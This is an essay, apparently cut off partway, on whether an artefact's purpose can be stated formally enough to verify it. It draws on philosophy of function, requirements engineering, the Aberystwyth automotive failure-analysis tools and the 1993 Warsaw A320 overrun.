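# Whether an artefact's intended purpose can be stated formally enough to verify its behaviour

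## What it means to check a system against its purpose

An artefact is an object or program that people make to serve a purpose, meaning an effect that someone wants in the world. Engineers can often prove mathematically that an artefact's behaviour meets a written specification. Whether the artefact also serves its purpose depends on how the specification relates to that purpose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of phone users who want an app that stops annoying calls from call centres. Developers turn this wish into instructions to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every *n* days, compare each incoming number with the list, and tell the phone's call-management system to refuse the call if the number is there and allow it otherwise. The instructions don't mention annoyance. An app can follow all of them and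 still let annoying calls through, because a call centre that takes a new number just after an update can ring until the next one. A proof that the app follows its instructions would be sound, but it would not show that the app stops annoying calls.

### Where an artefact's function comes from

Philosophers of technology use "function" to mean what an artefact, or one of its parts, is supposed to do in serving a purpose. They commonly describe artefacts as having a dual nature, made up of function and structure. A screwdriver's function is to turn screws, and its structure is a metal blade in a plastic handle. An electric screwdriver has the same function but a very different structure. An engineer can measure a screwdriver's structure but can't work out its function from those measurements alone. The philosopher Raymond Turner extends the idea to software, which has several layers of description.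 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a specification is structure relative to the intention above it and function relative to the algorithm below it, with the same pattern repeating down to the running machine.

The causal theory of function works badly for artefacts. On this theory, a thing's function is a physical capacity it has, as the heart has the capacity to pump blood. If the call filter starts blocking people in the owner's phonebook, the theory implies that the app has acquired a new function, but anyone who owned it would say that it had broken. The theory also can't distinguish what a phone is for from the heat it gives off during a long call.

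The intentional theory ties function to what a designer or user has in mind. That accounts for the blocked friends and the warm phone, since nobody intended either. But if the function is in someone's head, the theory still needs an explanation of how a thought attaches to a piece of hardware.

Eaton (2020) argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect for which earlier things of its kind were kept and copied. She draws this account from the philosophy of biology, chiefly from Ruth Millikan, and rejects makers' intentions, current uses and capacities as sources of function. No single person's wishes can alter a function that is fixed by selection history. The account is hard to apply to the first artefact of a kind, which has no predecessors, and engineers often work on such artefacts.

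Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas take something from each of these accounts. Their theory goes by the letters ICE, for intentional, causal-role and evolutionist, and its central notion is the use plan: a series of considered actions, including the handling of objects, by which someone pursues a goal. Putting water in the pot, filling the filter with grounds and switching on the percolator is a use plan for making coffee. As Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, define it, a person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, under these conditions:

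- The person believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it.
- The person can justify both beliefs from the evidence.
- The person has either passed the plan and these beliefs on to others, or received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

For the call filter, the capacity is refusing calls from listed numbers, and the plan is to install the app, leave it running and enjoy the quiet. The middle of the definition matters most for verification, because anyone who says that the app's function is to block listed numbers is also claiming that blocking them brings quiet. That claim, which is not in the developers' instructions, is about call centres at least as much as software.

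Any account of function must also allow for failure. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, observes that any artefact, such as a hammer, a telescope or an artificial hip, may malfunction, and infers that artefacts have an inherent normative aspect. The inference is a good one, because when an app that is supposed to block call centres lets them through, people say that something is wrong with the app. If "this app blocks call centres" were only a description, the failure would show only that the description was false. Kroes (2012), in *Proper functions and technical artefact kinds*, warns that if having the function is what makes something a television, then a broken television is not a television. A function must therefore be something that an artefact can have and fail to perform.

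Houkes and Vermaas find the norm in the use plan. Use is rational when the plan is effective, and proper when the plan has social standing, usually because recognised designers drew it up. Designers make mistakes, so use can be proper without being rational. Malfunction is roughly this case, in which someone follows the instructions but does not achieve the goal. In a later chapter, *Malfunctioning*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) concede that this explanation relies mostly on their theory of using and designing, and little on their theory of functions.

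This account also covers cases where designer and user want different things, though not neatly. Manufacturers produced aspirin as a painkiller, for occasional use in a high dose. Doctors now also prescribe it in a low daily dose against blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas say that the same tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under the other. Neither plan overrides the other, because recognised experts support both. Someone who opens a paint tin with a screwdriver also has a plan, but it lacks that standing. An established use can also lose its standing. Kroes imagines a community that has given up ironing and routinely props its doors open with flatirons. There, pressing a shirt with one is an accidental use, although the object is still a flatiron by kind.

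Not every intention behind a product counts as part of its purpose. A company may build phones to enlarge its market share, but Houkes and Vermaas point out that nobody would therefore classify the phones as market-share-enlargers. The motive plays no part in the plan that the company communicates to buyers. Other people's wishes are harder to set aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Buda and Primiero (2024) in which designers, developers, end users, policy makers and sellers all help determine what correct use is. Under this demanding standard, a system is correct only if every group's way of using it is compatible with the specification. A hospital that reminds patients of appointments through a call centre, for example, has an interest in the call filter that differs from the owner's interest in an undisturbed dinner. Correctness is always relative to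 a plan and a group of people, so someone has to choose both before formal work can begin.

### What gives a specification its authority

A specification is a statement of what a system must do at its interface with the world, by which people judge its correctness. The second half of that definition is Turner's contribution. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, starts from the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Writing z ∣ x for "z divides x", the definition is:

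Gcd(x, y, z) ≝ (z ∣ x) ∧ (z ∣ y) ∧ ∀w ((w ∣ x ∧ w ∣ y) → w ≤ z)

This is a piece of arithmetic and specifies nothing. It becomes a specification when someone takes it to govern a program, for instance one that runs Euclid's ancient method of repeated division. If P(x, y, z) means that the program, given x and y, outputs z, then correctness is the condition:

∀x ∀y ∀z (P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z))

Suppose that someone finds the same program on a piece of paper, written in an unfamiliar programming language, runs it on a few inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The formula and its logical relation to the program are the same, but the formula is now a theory of the program. If the two disagree, the investigator changes the formula, whereas an engineer working from a specification would change the program.

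Turner makes the same distinction between a specification and a model. A model describes a system, so it is at fault if the two don't match, whereas a specification prescribes what the system should be, so a mismatch is the system's fault. For example, a surveyor's drawing of a finished house is a model, but the same drawing becomes a specification when a builder is told to build another house from it.

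Most specifications begin as theories about what clients want. Developers interview clients, run focus groups and form what Turner calls a theory of the clients' demands, which they revise when a client objects. When they stop revising it and start building, the theory has "hardened into a rule", a phrase Turner takes from Wittgenstein, and any later discrepancy is treated as the program's fault. Turner admits that this is an idealisation, and that real projects move back and forth between revising the theory and treating it as a rule. Treating the theory as a rule gives it authority over the program, but adds no evidence that it was right about the clients.

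Suppose the call filter follows its blacklist exactly, but the phone still keeps ringing. For Turner, a system malfunctions when its behaviour departs from its specification, so the app is working correctly. For Houkes and Vermaas, a malfunction is the failure of an accepted plan to reach its goal, so the same app is malfunctioning. In 1950, Alan Turing called a failure to carry out the program an "error of functioning", and used "error of conclusion" for cases where a machine carries out its program correctly but does not accomplish the task (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Proof against a specification can rule out errors in the program, but it can rule out errors of conclusion only if it also includes the task.

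### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Pamela Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic matters such as what a requirement means. The framework they developed reached its settled form in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo page for students, summarises its definitions, which rest on a distinction of grammatical mood. An optative statement expresses how people would like the world to be because of the machine, while an indicative statement describes how the world is regardless of the machine.

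- A *requirement* is optative. It is a condition on the world that the customer wants the system to bring about.
- A *domain assumption* is indicative. It is a statement about the surroundings that holds whatever the system does.
- A *specification* is optative too, but builders can implement it directly, and meeting it helps to satisfy the requirement.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) adds that the three differ in where they apply. Requirements concern the environment and may leave out the machine. A specification may mention only shared phenomena, which are the events and states that belong to both the machine and the environment, such as a button press or a motor switching on.

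His lift example shows how a machine can have effects beyond its own interface. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor. The control computer has no direct access to the car's position, but it can switch the motor and read a sensor, and it can rely on fixed properties of its surroundings. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts upwards for another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification "when the sensor comes on, switch off the motor" therefore brings the car to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car coasted 20 inches instead, perhaps because it was heavier, the same program would still meet its specification but would stop the car nearly a foot too high.

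The link between the three kinds of statement is the satisfaction argument. With W for the domain assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement:

W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone, a reading Jackson insists on. If the formula meant only that R happens to hold whenever W and S do, it would be another claim about the environment and would itself need support. An engineer who needs a further fact to derive R from W and S has left that fact out of W.

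W and S must also be consistent. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* includes this condition explicitly in the argument. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose W includes the phone maker's guarantee that a call from a saved contact always rings, along with the facts that the owner's bank is a saved contact, that its number is on the blacklist, and that it calls. If S requires that no blacklisted number ever ring, W and S contradict each other. One can then validly derive both R and its negation in a few lines, even though no possible phone satisfies both W and S.

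For the call filter the argument runs as follows.

- R: no call from a call centre makes the phone ring.
- S: whenever a call arrives from a number on the blacklist, the app signals the call-management system to refuse it.
- W1: every call from a call centre shows a number that belongs to a call centre.
- W2: every number that belongs to a call centre is on the blacklist.
- W3: whenever the app signals a refusal, the phone does not ring.

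Any call from a call centre shows a call-centre number (W1). That number is on the list (W2), so the app signals a refusal (S) and the phone stays silent (W3). R follows logically from these statements, but W2 is false for up to *n* days at a time, and W1 is false whenever a caller forges the displayed number.

Setting out the argument at least shows where it could be repaired. One can replace W2 with the weaker assumption that the list contains every number a call centre has used for more than *n* days. The proof then establishes only that calls from those numbers don't make the phone ring. If the list is updated weekly, this requirement never covers a firm that changes its numbers every five days. The new proof is better because its premises are closer to the truth, but the owner may well find its conclusion too weak to be useful.

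Assumptions of this sort fail in ordinary engineering as well. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car whose handbrake is meant to release itself when the driver wants to set off. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants, so the designers assume that the driver wants to start if and only if the accelerator is down, and that the accelerator is down if and only if the engine is revving up. They therefore specify that the brake releases when the engine speed rises. But switching on the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake would release on a parked car even though the software met its specification. To find such cases, van Lamsweerde negates each assumption in turn and searches for circumstances that would make the negation true. He would then amend the assumption or give the driver a button.

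Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, use traffic lights to show how much an argument can depend on W, the assumptions about the world. The specification is that crossing directions never show green together. To conclude from this that crossing cars never collide, one must also assume that drivers obey the lights and that their brakes work. The lecturers call the argument hand-wavy even with these assumptions, and suggest, not very seriously, that steel walls rising on red would remove the need for the assumption about drivers.

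Before any of these statements can be true or false, its words must refer to something. Zave and Jackson use designations, which are informal rules for recognising what a formal term refers to. Jackson shows how hard it is to write a good one. "x is the mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers count, "natural mother" leaves the same doubt about surrogates, and "genetic mother" is adequate only until genetic engineering makes it ambiguous. An airline's "flight" is harder still, because a cancelled flight may or may not count as a flight, and two planes may together fly one busy shuttle service. He would designate only planes, take-offs and landings, which people can recognise reliably, and define anything else in terms of those. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of the field, still cites Zave and Jackson for the warning against vague and abstract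 terms.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control-panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed only whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson counts this as a missing designation, since nobody had specified what "valve shut" referred to. In the call filter, "number on the blacklist" is easy to designate, and "call centre" can be designated adequately. "Annoying" may be impossible to designate, and at the least its meaning differs between two people in the same household, yet the wish was about annoying calls.

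### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes what the people concerned want. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides each in two. His verification covers whether the program satisfies the specification S and whether S, given the domain properties, satisfies the requirements R, so it includes the satisfaction argument. His validation covers whether the analysts have found all the relevant requirements and whether they have found and understood all the relevant domain properties.

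If the statements are precise enough, both of his verification questions have objective answers, and a computer could in principle settle them. In practice, people seldom write R and W precisely enough, and they do the second check by hand or skip it. In his view, the validation questions stay subjective because two competent people can disagree about what is true of the world or what the client needs.

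His example is a door that opens to a password. The requirement is that only authorised people enter, and the specification is that a valid password unlocks the door. The step from the specification to the requirement assumes that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. That may be close enough to true in an office. In a home for the elderly, the residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them, so the door lets anyone in, even though it runs the same verified program as the office door.

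The framework helps to locate a failure of this kind. If R cannot be derived, then according to Godfrey and colleagues the requirement is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers have assumed too little about the surroundings. The framework helps less when R can be derived. *The engineering roles of requirements and specification* credits the reference model that grew out of Zave and Jackson's work with separating requirements from specifications, but objects that it does not explain how to use the separation to assure that a system is valid. The objection is fair, because engineers can use W, S ⊢ R to identify which sentences they have to check against the world, but they still have to do the checking through fieldwork.

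### The formal notions

A handful of technical terms cover most of the ways in which people write specifications and check systems against them.

A *precondition* is what must hold before a piece of a program runs, and a *postcondition* is what must hold afterwards. Euclid's program divides x by y in its first step, so it needs the precondition that y is not zero. Its postcondition is that the output is the greatest common divisor of the two inputs. A program that runs forever and outputs nothing would satisfy Turner's correctness condition for Euclid's program, because it never gives a wrong output. Pairs of preconditions and postconditions often have this loophole, so engineers who want to guarantee an answer have to prove separately that the program stops.

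Pre- and postconditions suit programs that start, compute and finish. A call filter runs all day, and for such systems engineers use a *temporal-logic formula*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Writing □ for "at every moment" and ◇ for "at that moment or some later one", two formulas for the filter are:

□ (a listed number calls → the phone does not ring for that call)

□ (an unlisted number calls → ◇ the phone rings for that call)

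The first formula is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and the second is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. Jackson holds that a specification is usable only if engineers can reduce it to statements of these two forms, with a time limit on the liveness property. Leaving one out is dangerous. For example, an app that refuses every call satisfies the first formula.

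*Model checking* tests such a formula by exhaustive search. The engineer represents the program as a set of states with transitions between them, and an algorithm searches the states for a run that breaks the formula. The filter needs only a few states (idle, call arrived, number compared, refused, ringing), so the search would be very quick. Large programs have too many states to visit one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the state diagram is a hypothesis about what the program can do. In Turner's terms it is a model, and it can represent the code incorrectly.

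In *theorem proving*, the engineer represents the program by axioms and rules of inference and deduces the specification from them as a theorem. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as it must for Euclid's program, but it takes much more labour. Philosophers of computing have long disputed whether any such proof establishes anything about the physical machine or the intention behind it.

A *Markov decision process* represents purpose differently, as a numerical reward to be maximised. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken, and a reward for each step. The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total reward. Behaviour is judged by how much reward it earns, with no line between correct and incorrect.

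For the call filter, suppose that letting a nuisance call ring has a reward of −1 and refusing a wanted call has a reward of −10. If a call is a nuisance with probability *p*, letting it ring has an expected reward of −*p* and refusing it has an expected reward of −10(1 − *p*). Refusing is better when *p* is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. Unlike the blacklist, this method can handle uncertain callers, but it relies on the number ten to express the owner's purpose. If the designers had chosen two instead, the app would refuse any call with a nuisance probability above 2/3, and a proof that it follows the best policy would be equally valid.

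### Three separate questions

Whether engineers can verify that an artefact serves its purpose depends on whether they can express that purpose in a formal language, show that the expression is faithful to what people want and to how the world works, and check the artefact's behaviour against the expression.

For Euclid's program all the answers are yes, because its purpose was mathematical to begin with. In other cases the answers differ. In Jackson's example, a customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalise and is exactly what the customer means, but no program can ensure it with ordinary lift equipment, which cannot tell one passenger from another. With the call filter, checking the code against the blacklist rule is routine, and the only doubt is whether the rule is faithful to the wish behind it.

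Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish, because two sorts of evidence bear on it. A developer can find out whether call centres change their numbers every five days. But whether "no calls from call centres" is what the owner wanted depends on the owner's intentions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that verifying a specification against clients' intentions would require access to their mental states. Engineers can postpone that question by writing down a more general goal and proving that the requirement achieves it. Van Lamsweerde recommends chains of such satisfaction arguments, which link each concern to a higher-level one, such as the brake control to the engine speed and the engine speed to the driver's wish to set off. Each link adds its own assumptions, and there is no higher goal against which to check the topmost statement, so somebody has to ask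 the driver whether it is right.

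## Car electrical circuits: labelling behaviour with purposes

Car headlamps are a convenient first case because their purpose is undisputed. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, began writing software that predicts how a car's electrical systems will behave when a part fails and reports the result in terms of the systems' purposes. Chris Price, Neal Snooke and Jonathan Bell worked on how to record those purposes.

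The software automates failure mode and effects analysis, a routine safety check in the car and aerospace industries. An engineer lists the ways each component can fail and works out what each failure would do to the system. For example, a wire may break or short to the battery, and a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet) may stick open. The engineer scores each effect from 1 to 10 for severity, difficulty of detection and frequency, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. Price and Pugh, in *Interpreting Simulation with Functional Labels*, give 100 as a common threshold above which engineers look for a better design.

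Even a simple headlight circuit has 92 failure modes. Numerical simulators can calculate the currents for each one, but they need details such as wire lengths, which designers decide late. They also produce pages of values, when the engineer mainly wants to know whether the lights came on.

### Simulating a circuit without exact values

The Aberystwyth simulator allows only three resistances: zero (a closed switch), load (a lamp) and infinity (a broken wire). *Combining Functional and Structural Reasoning for Safety Analysis of Electrical Designs* (Price, Pugh and colleagues, 1997) describes how the simulator finds where current flows. The simulator labels each end of each component with the number of loads a path must cross to reach the battery's negative terminal, and the number to reach the positive one. If no path exists, the number is infinity.

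Suppose a battery, a switch and a lamp form a loop. When the switch is closed, the lamp's two ends are labelled 1/0 and 0/1. Neither label contains infinity and the two differ, so the program marks the lamp active. Opening the switch cuts off the positive terminal and puts an infinity in both labels, so the program marks the lamp inactive. If a stray wire bridges the lamp, both ends are labelled 0/0, and the program marks the lamp inactive because the current bypasses it.

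The program analyses a circuit containing a relay in repeated passes. It starts with the relay's switch open and checks whether current flows through the coil. If so, it closes the switch and analyses the network again, continuing until nothing changes or it finds a feedback loop. To simulate a fault, it substitutes a description of the failed component. For instance, a relay with a burnt-out coil has a switch whose resistance is always infinite.

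### Trigger, effect and purpose

The simulation lists the active and inactive components. Price and Pugh interpret this list by attaching "functional labels" to the states that matter to a user. The label "main beam", for instance, applies when the left and right main headlights are both active. Price, Snooke and Lewis point out in *A layered approach to automated electrical safety analysis in automotive environments* (2006) that such labels don't depend on how a system works. A windscreen washer has the same function whether a motor or a hand pump squirts the water. Engineers can therefore reuse the labels across car models and change only the links to components.

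A later version of the language has a fuller notion of function. According to Bell, Snooke and Price, in *Functional decomposition for interpretation of model based simulation*, an object has a function if an external trigger results in an external effect and the object thereby achieves an intended goal. Bell (2004), in *Towards a language for interpretation of simulation of engineered systems*, gives the ingredients of a main-beam function. In the notation of the later paper, they look roughly like this:

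```
FUNCTION headlamps_main
ACHIEVES light_road_ahead
BY
  light_switch_head AND dip_switch_main
TRIGGERS
  left_main_lit AND right_main_lit

PURPOSE light_road_ahead
DESCRIPTION "Light road ahead"
FAILURE_CONSEQUENCE "Road not lit"
```

The line above TRIGGERS is the trigger, and the line below it is the effect. The purpose has its own record, which can also hold a severity score. Bell gives this one an 8. The trigger and effect can each be true or false, so there are four outcomes.

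| Trigger | Effect | Outcome | For the main beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Inoperative | The driver has not selected it, and it is off |
| True | False | Failed | The driver has selected it, but at least one lamp is dark |
| False | True | Unexpected | Both lamps are on without the driver selecting them |
| True | True | Achieved | The driver has selected it, and both lamps are on |

Bell and colleagues distinguish "failed" from "unexpected" because the consequences usually differ. For example, a main beam that fails to light leaves the driver in the dark, while one that lights unexpectedly dazzles oncoming drivers.

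Because the effect joins the lamps with AND, a fault that keeps only the left lamp on leaves the effect false, so the outcome is "inoperative" and the fault goes unnoticed. *Functional modelling for SoftFMEA* (Bell, 2003) describes this problem with sidelights and gives the usual remedy of defining a function for each lamp. A year later, Bell conceded that arguably no such function exists, since one headlamp alone serves no purpose, and suggested attaching the consequences of unexpected behaviour to the lamp's output.

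A warning made up of a light and a buzzer is also two effects joined by AND, but either one alone still gives the driver some information. Bell scores the loss of the whole warning at 7, the light alone at 5 and the buzzer alone at 4. In the later language, the modeller can express this by giving each signal its own purpose. Bell and colleagues treat one dark brake light, however, as complete failure, if only because the car is then illegal to drive. The modeller cannot tell from the circuit alone which treatment is right, and has to know what drivers and the law require.

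The early tool also missed brief effects, such as a seat-belt chime that sounds for a few seconds, because it checked functions only after the circuit had settled. Bell (2006), in *Interpretation of simulation for model-based design analysis of engineered systems*, extends the language to cover sequences of effects, late effects, and functions that depend on the state of other functions, as warnings do.

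### A headlamp circuit, working and faulty

Price and colleagues test their headlight circuit by switching the dipped beam on and off, then the main beam on and off, then the dipped beam on again. The program runs this sequence on the intact circuit and records which functions occur. It then repeats the run for each fault and lists the differences. The table shows the first four steps for two faults, a break in the wire from the dipped-beam switch and a main-beam relay stuck open.

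| Driver's action | Intact circuit | Broken wire | Stuck relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch dipped beam on | Dipped beam | **No lights** | Dipped beam |
| Switch dipped beam off | No lights | No lights | No lights |
| Switch main beam on | Main beam | Main beam | **No lights** |
| Switch main beam off | No lights | No lights | No lights |

For the broken wire, the tool reports that the dipped beam was expected when its switch closed but that no lights came on. For the stuck relay, a report in the style of the later language would read:

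> Function headlamps_main failed because expected effects left_main_lit and right_main_lit were absent. Consequences are road not lit. Severity 8.

If the fault also scored 3 for detection and 2 for frequency, its risk priority number would be 48. The 1997 system, FLAME, leaves the score blank for some complicated effects, for the engineer to fill in.

Some faults switch on things that should be off. *AutoSteve*, Price's account of FLAME's commercial successor, describes a headlamp circuit in which the left lamp cluster lost its connection to ground, and eight lamps lit instead of two. The engineer at first blamed the model, but the simulation showed current running backwards through shared fuses and switches into circuits that should have been dead.

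All these comparisons treat the intact circuit as correct. If the designer had swapped the wires to the two switches, the intact run would record main beam as the proper response to the dipped-beam switch, and the analysis would accept it. Bell acknowledges in a 2003 report that this method does not verify the design.

Catching such a mistake requires a statement of intent that doesn't come from the circuit, and the trigger can supply one. AutoSteve uses a similar statement to look for sneak circuits, which are unintended paths that let one system activate another. In a well-known aircraft example, the emergency switch for the cargo doors could lower the landing gear. The engineer declares which switch settings may activate each function. The tool then tries every combination of settings and reports any function that is on when it should be off, or off when it should be on.

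The Aberystwyth group also built a prototype that compared all the states a circuit could reach with a formal chart of the states it was supposed to have. Price says it stayed a prototype because car engineers weren't writing such charts for whole systems.

### Use in the car industry

By 1997, Ford and Jaguar had been using FLAME experimentally for more than a year. It could simulate about 85% of a modern car's circuitry, and the rest was mostly analogue circuits that depend on exact values. Price and colleagues estimate that the headlight analysis would take an engineer at least a week by hand. With FLAME it took half a day at most, including ten minutes of computing and a couple of hours for the engineer to check the results. FLAME always described the same effect in the same words, so after a design change it could show the engineer only the entries that differed. For example, giving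 the main and dipped beams separate fuses changed just eight entries.

Ford later adopted AutoSteve internationally. Price reports that the tool cut the time needed to analyse complex systems from several months to less than a day. A 2001 brochure from FirstEarth, the company that sold AutoSteve, quotes a Ford manager as saying that it paid for itself on its first production project.

Aberystwyth University's *Automated Design Analysis and Generation of Diagnostics* gives larger figures. Ford estimated in 1999 that AutoSteve was saving it about $20 million a year. In 2009, a wiring harness maker used the tools to find a saving of 50 cents per harness, or $2.5 million over five million harnesses. Mentor Graphics, which bought FirstEarth in 2003, told the university in 2012 that more than 200 vehicle makers and major suppliers had tools containing the technology.

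All these figures come from people with an interest in the tools. Ford's estimate comes from a business case for a company prize, and the university was documenting the impact of its own research. The figures also measure time and money, not how many dangerous faults the tools kept out of production cars. The tools' wide adoption is stronger evidence that the reports were useful, because companies had to change their design processes to use them.

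### Two other ways of modelling a device

In 1986, V. Sembugamoorthy and B. Chandrasekaran published a language called functional representation. It represents a function as a device's response to a stimulus and records the chain of states that leads to the response. For the main beam, the driver closes the switch, current flows through the relay's coil, the relay closes and the lamps light. The last state in the chain represents the purpose, and a program can follow the chain to find which step a fault would interrupt.

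Price and Pugh object that the modeller has to write such a chain in advance, for a working device. To reason about a stuck relay, the modeller must also list the components each step relies on, and rewrite the model when the circuit changes. A chain written for the main beam also does not show that a fault might light eight lamps. These objections have force for failure analysis, although Price and Pugh designed a rival scheme. However, Chandrasekaran's language records why the designer expected the effect to occur, which a functional label does not.

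John Gero's function-behaviour-structure scheme, first published in 1990, describes the design process. A turbocharger's functions, for example, include increasing an engine's power. The designer uses these functions to derive the expected behaviour, such as the air flow at various engine speeds, and then chooses a structure of compressor, turbine and shaft. The designer tests or simulates that structure to find its actual behaviour and compares this with the expected behaviour.

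A computer can make that comparison if both behaviours are numerical. But the designer has to decide how much air flow will give enough power, and Gero's scheme has no direct link between function and structure that would let a check skip this decision. Gero also allows designers to revise the functions as they learn what their materials can do, so a turbocharger might pass its evaluation partly because its designer changed its intended function.

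### The step from effect to purpose

If someone changed the purpose of the main-beam function from "Light road ahead" to "Keep the battery warm" and changed nothing else, the program would reach the same four outcomes in the same circumstances. Only the wording of its reports would change, because the program checks whether the trigger produces the effect and then prints whatever purpose a person has attached to that effect.

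The label cannot come from the components either. Bell's 2003 report notes that a brake lamp and a headlamp might be identical in the simulator, although one warns the driver behind and the other lights the road. Price's sample report for an airbag circuit lists "possible death of occupants" as an effect of a stuck relay. The simulator had derived only that the airbag and its warning lamp would not operate, and the connection to a death came from human knowledge of crashes.

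In terms of the satisfaction argument, the trigger and effect together form a specification, and the requirement is that light falls on the road. The model omits the domain assumptions that would connect them, such as that the lamps point forwards, their lenses are clean and the bulbs are bright enough. Price and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption can fail. A corroded switch contact can dim a bulb, but their simulator marks the bulb active as long as any current flows. FirstEarth later developed tools that used numerical simulation, which can account for the amount of current, but a bright lamp would still count as a success even if it pointed away from the road.

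Bell suggests that interpretation may be necessary only because the simulator does not simulate the whole world, which is partly right. A model that included the beam, the road surface and the weather could calculate how much light reaches an obstacle 100 metres ahead, so the program could check much of what is now only a label. But someone would still have to decide how much light is enough, and for which drivers.

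Even where an effect is a good sign of the purpose, the definition of the effect can be too loose. In *Hierarchical Functional Reasoning*, Snooke and Price consider a general "main lights" function that either main or dipped beam satisfies. If a fault produces dipped beam when the driver selects main beam, this function still appears to be working. They propose marking it "partially achieved" whenever the functions beneath it are not the expected ones. Bell and colleagues discuss a similar case in which the wrong ring of a cooker heats up. They say the cooking function is arguably achieved, because a cook who notices can move the pan. Whether that counts as success depends on the cook and on what was already on the hot ring.

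### Whether a mathematics of purpose is missing

Some advocates of what they call a "telic science" (from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "purpose") argue that the problem isn't specific to any one modelling language, because no general mathematics of function exists. Physics explains a system by its parts, and has equations that apply equally to sound waves and epidemics. Questions about function concern how a system's surroundings select or use it, and no comparable formalism relates the role of a word in a sentence to that of a neuron in a brain. On this view, optimisation and game theory don't provide one, because they apply only after someone has decided what the goals are and who has them.

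The identical lamps support part of this argument, since their purposes depend on their place in the car. But the claim that function lacks a formal treatment is too strong. Yoshinobu Kitamura and Riichiro Mizoguchi helped to create a language for function and behaviour in 1995, and later built an ontology of function, a vocabulary with formally defined terms and relations. They treat a function as a role that a behaviour plays in relation to a goal, and they separate what a device achieves from how it achieves it. Engineers at the Japanese manufacturer Sumitomo Electric used their framework to share design knowledge about production machinery.

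Chandrasekaran and John Josephson distinguished five meanings of "behaviour" and two of "function" in engineering. Stefano Borgo and colleagues, including Pieter Vermaas of the use-plan theory, later expressed these meanings in formal logic within DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology of objects, events and qualities. The formal definitions make it possible to see where two engineers mean different things by the same word, and help in combining databases that describe functions differently.

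These ontologies give engineers a precise way to write down a function once they know it. None of them gives a method for calculating a thing's function from its surroundings, so the more modest form of the telic argument still stands. The lack of such a method matters much less for headlamps, whose purpose the designers already know, than it would for someone trying to work out what an unfamiliar organ or machine is for. To check that the lamps serve that purpose, the designers need a model of how light reaches the road, which ordinary optics can provide.

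## The Airbus A320 braking logic and the Warsaw overrun of 1993

The Aberystwyth tools checked the lamps but did not model the road. Designers of an airliner's braking system have to account for the runway, because some of the braking devices must stay locked in the air and work as soon as the aircraft lands. The computers that release these devices rely only on sensor readings. When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, its sensors did not register the landing for nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

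### The landing

Flight 2904 from Frankfurt carried 64 passengers and six crew. The captain was returning to work after an illness, and according to the University of Bielefeld's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a senior training captain sat in the other seat to monitor the flying. A cold front was bringing heavy rain to the airport, and the crew of an aircraft that had just landed reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind along the flight path. Pilots add speed as a reserve in windshear, and Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 extra knots.

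The tower, using delayed weather data, reported a wind with a headwind component, but the aircraft had a strong tailwind. It descended through 50 feet at 159 knots, 29 knots above its normal approach speed. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot had banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched first. Polish investigators reconstructed what followed from the flight recorder.

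| Time (UTC) | Metres past the start of the runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 | 170 | Right main leg touches down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose leg touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 | 164 | Crew select full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 | 154 | Left main leg registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully out |
| 15:34:01 | about 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes start to work |
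| 15:34:02 | 1,900 | 132 | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 | 72 | End of runway |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 | 58 | Aircraft hits an embankment |

The crew had tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact. The aircraft covered 755 metres, over a quarter of the runway, before any braking device responded. It slid over the embankment and caught fire. The training captain died in the impact, and a passenger overcome by smoke also died.

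### The conditions for braking

Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers turn the engines' exhaust forwards. Either could bring an aircraft down if it deployed fully in flight, so the designers locked both until the sensors registered a landing. The investigators give these conditions:

- *Spoilers* extend, once the crew select them, if the struts (shock absorbers) of both main legs have compressed, or if the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 72 knots. A strut needs a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress.
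- *Reversers* deploy, once the crew select them, if both main struts have compressed.
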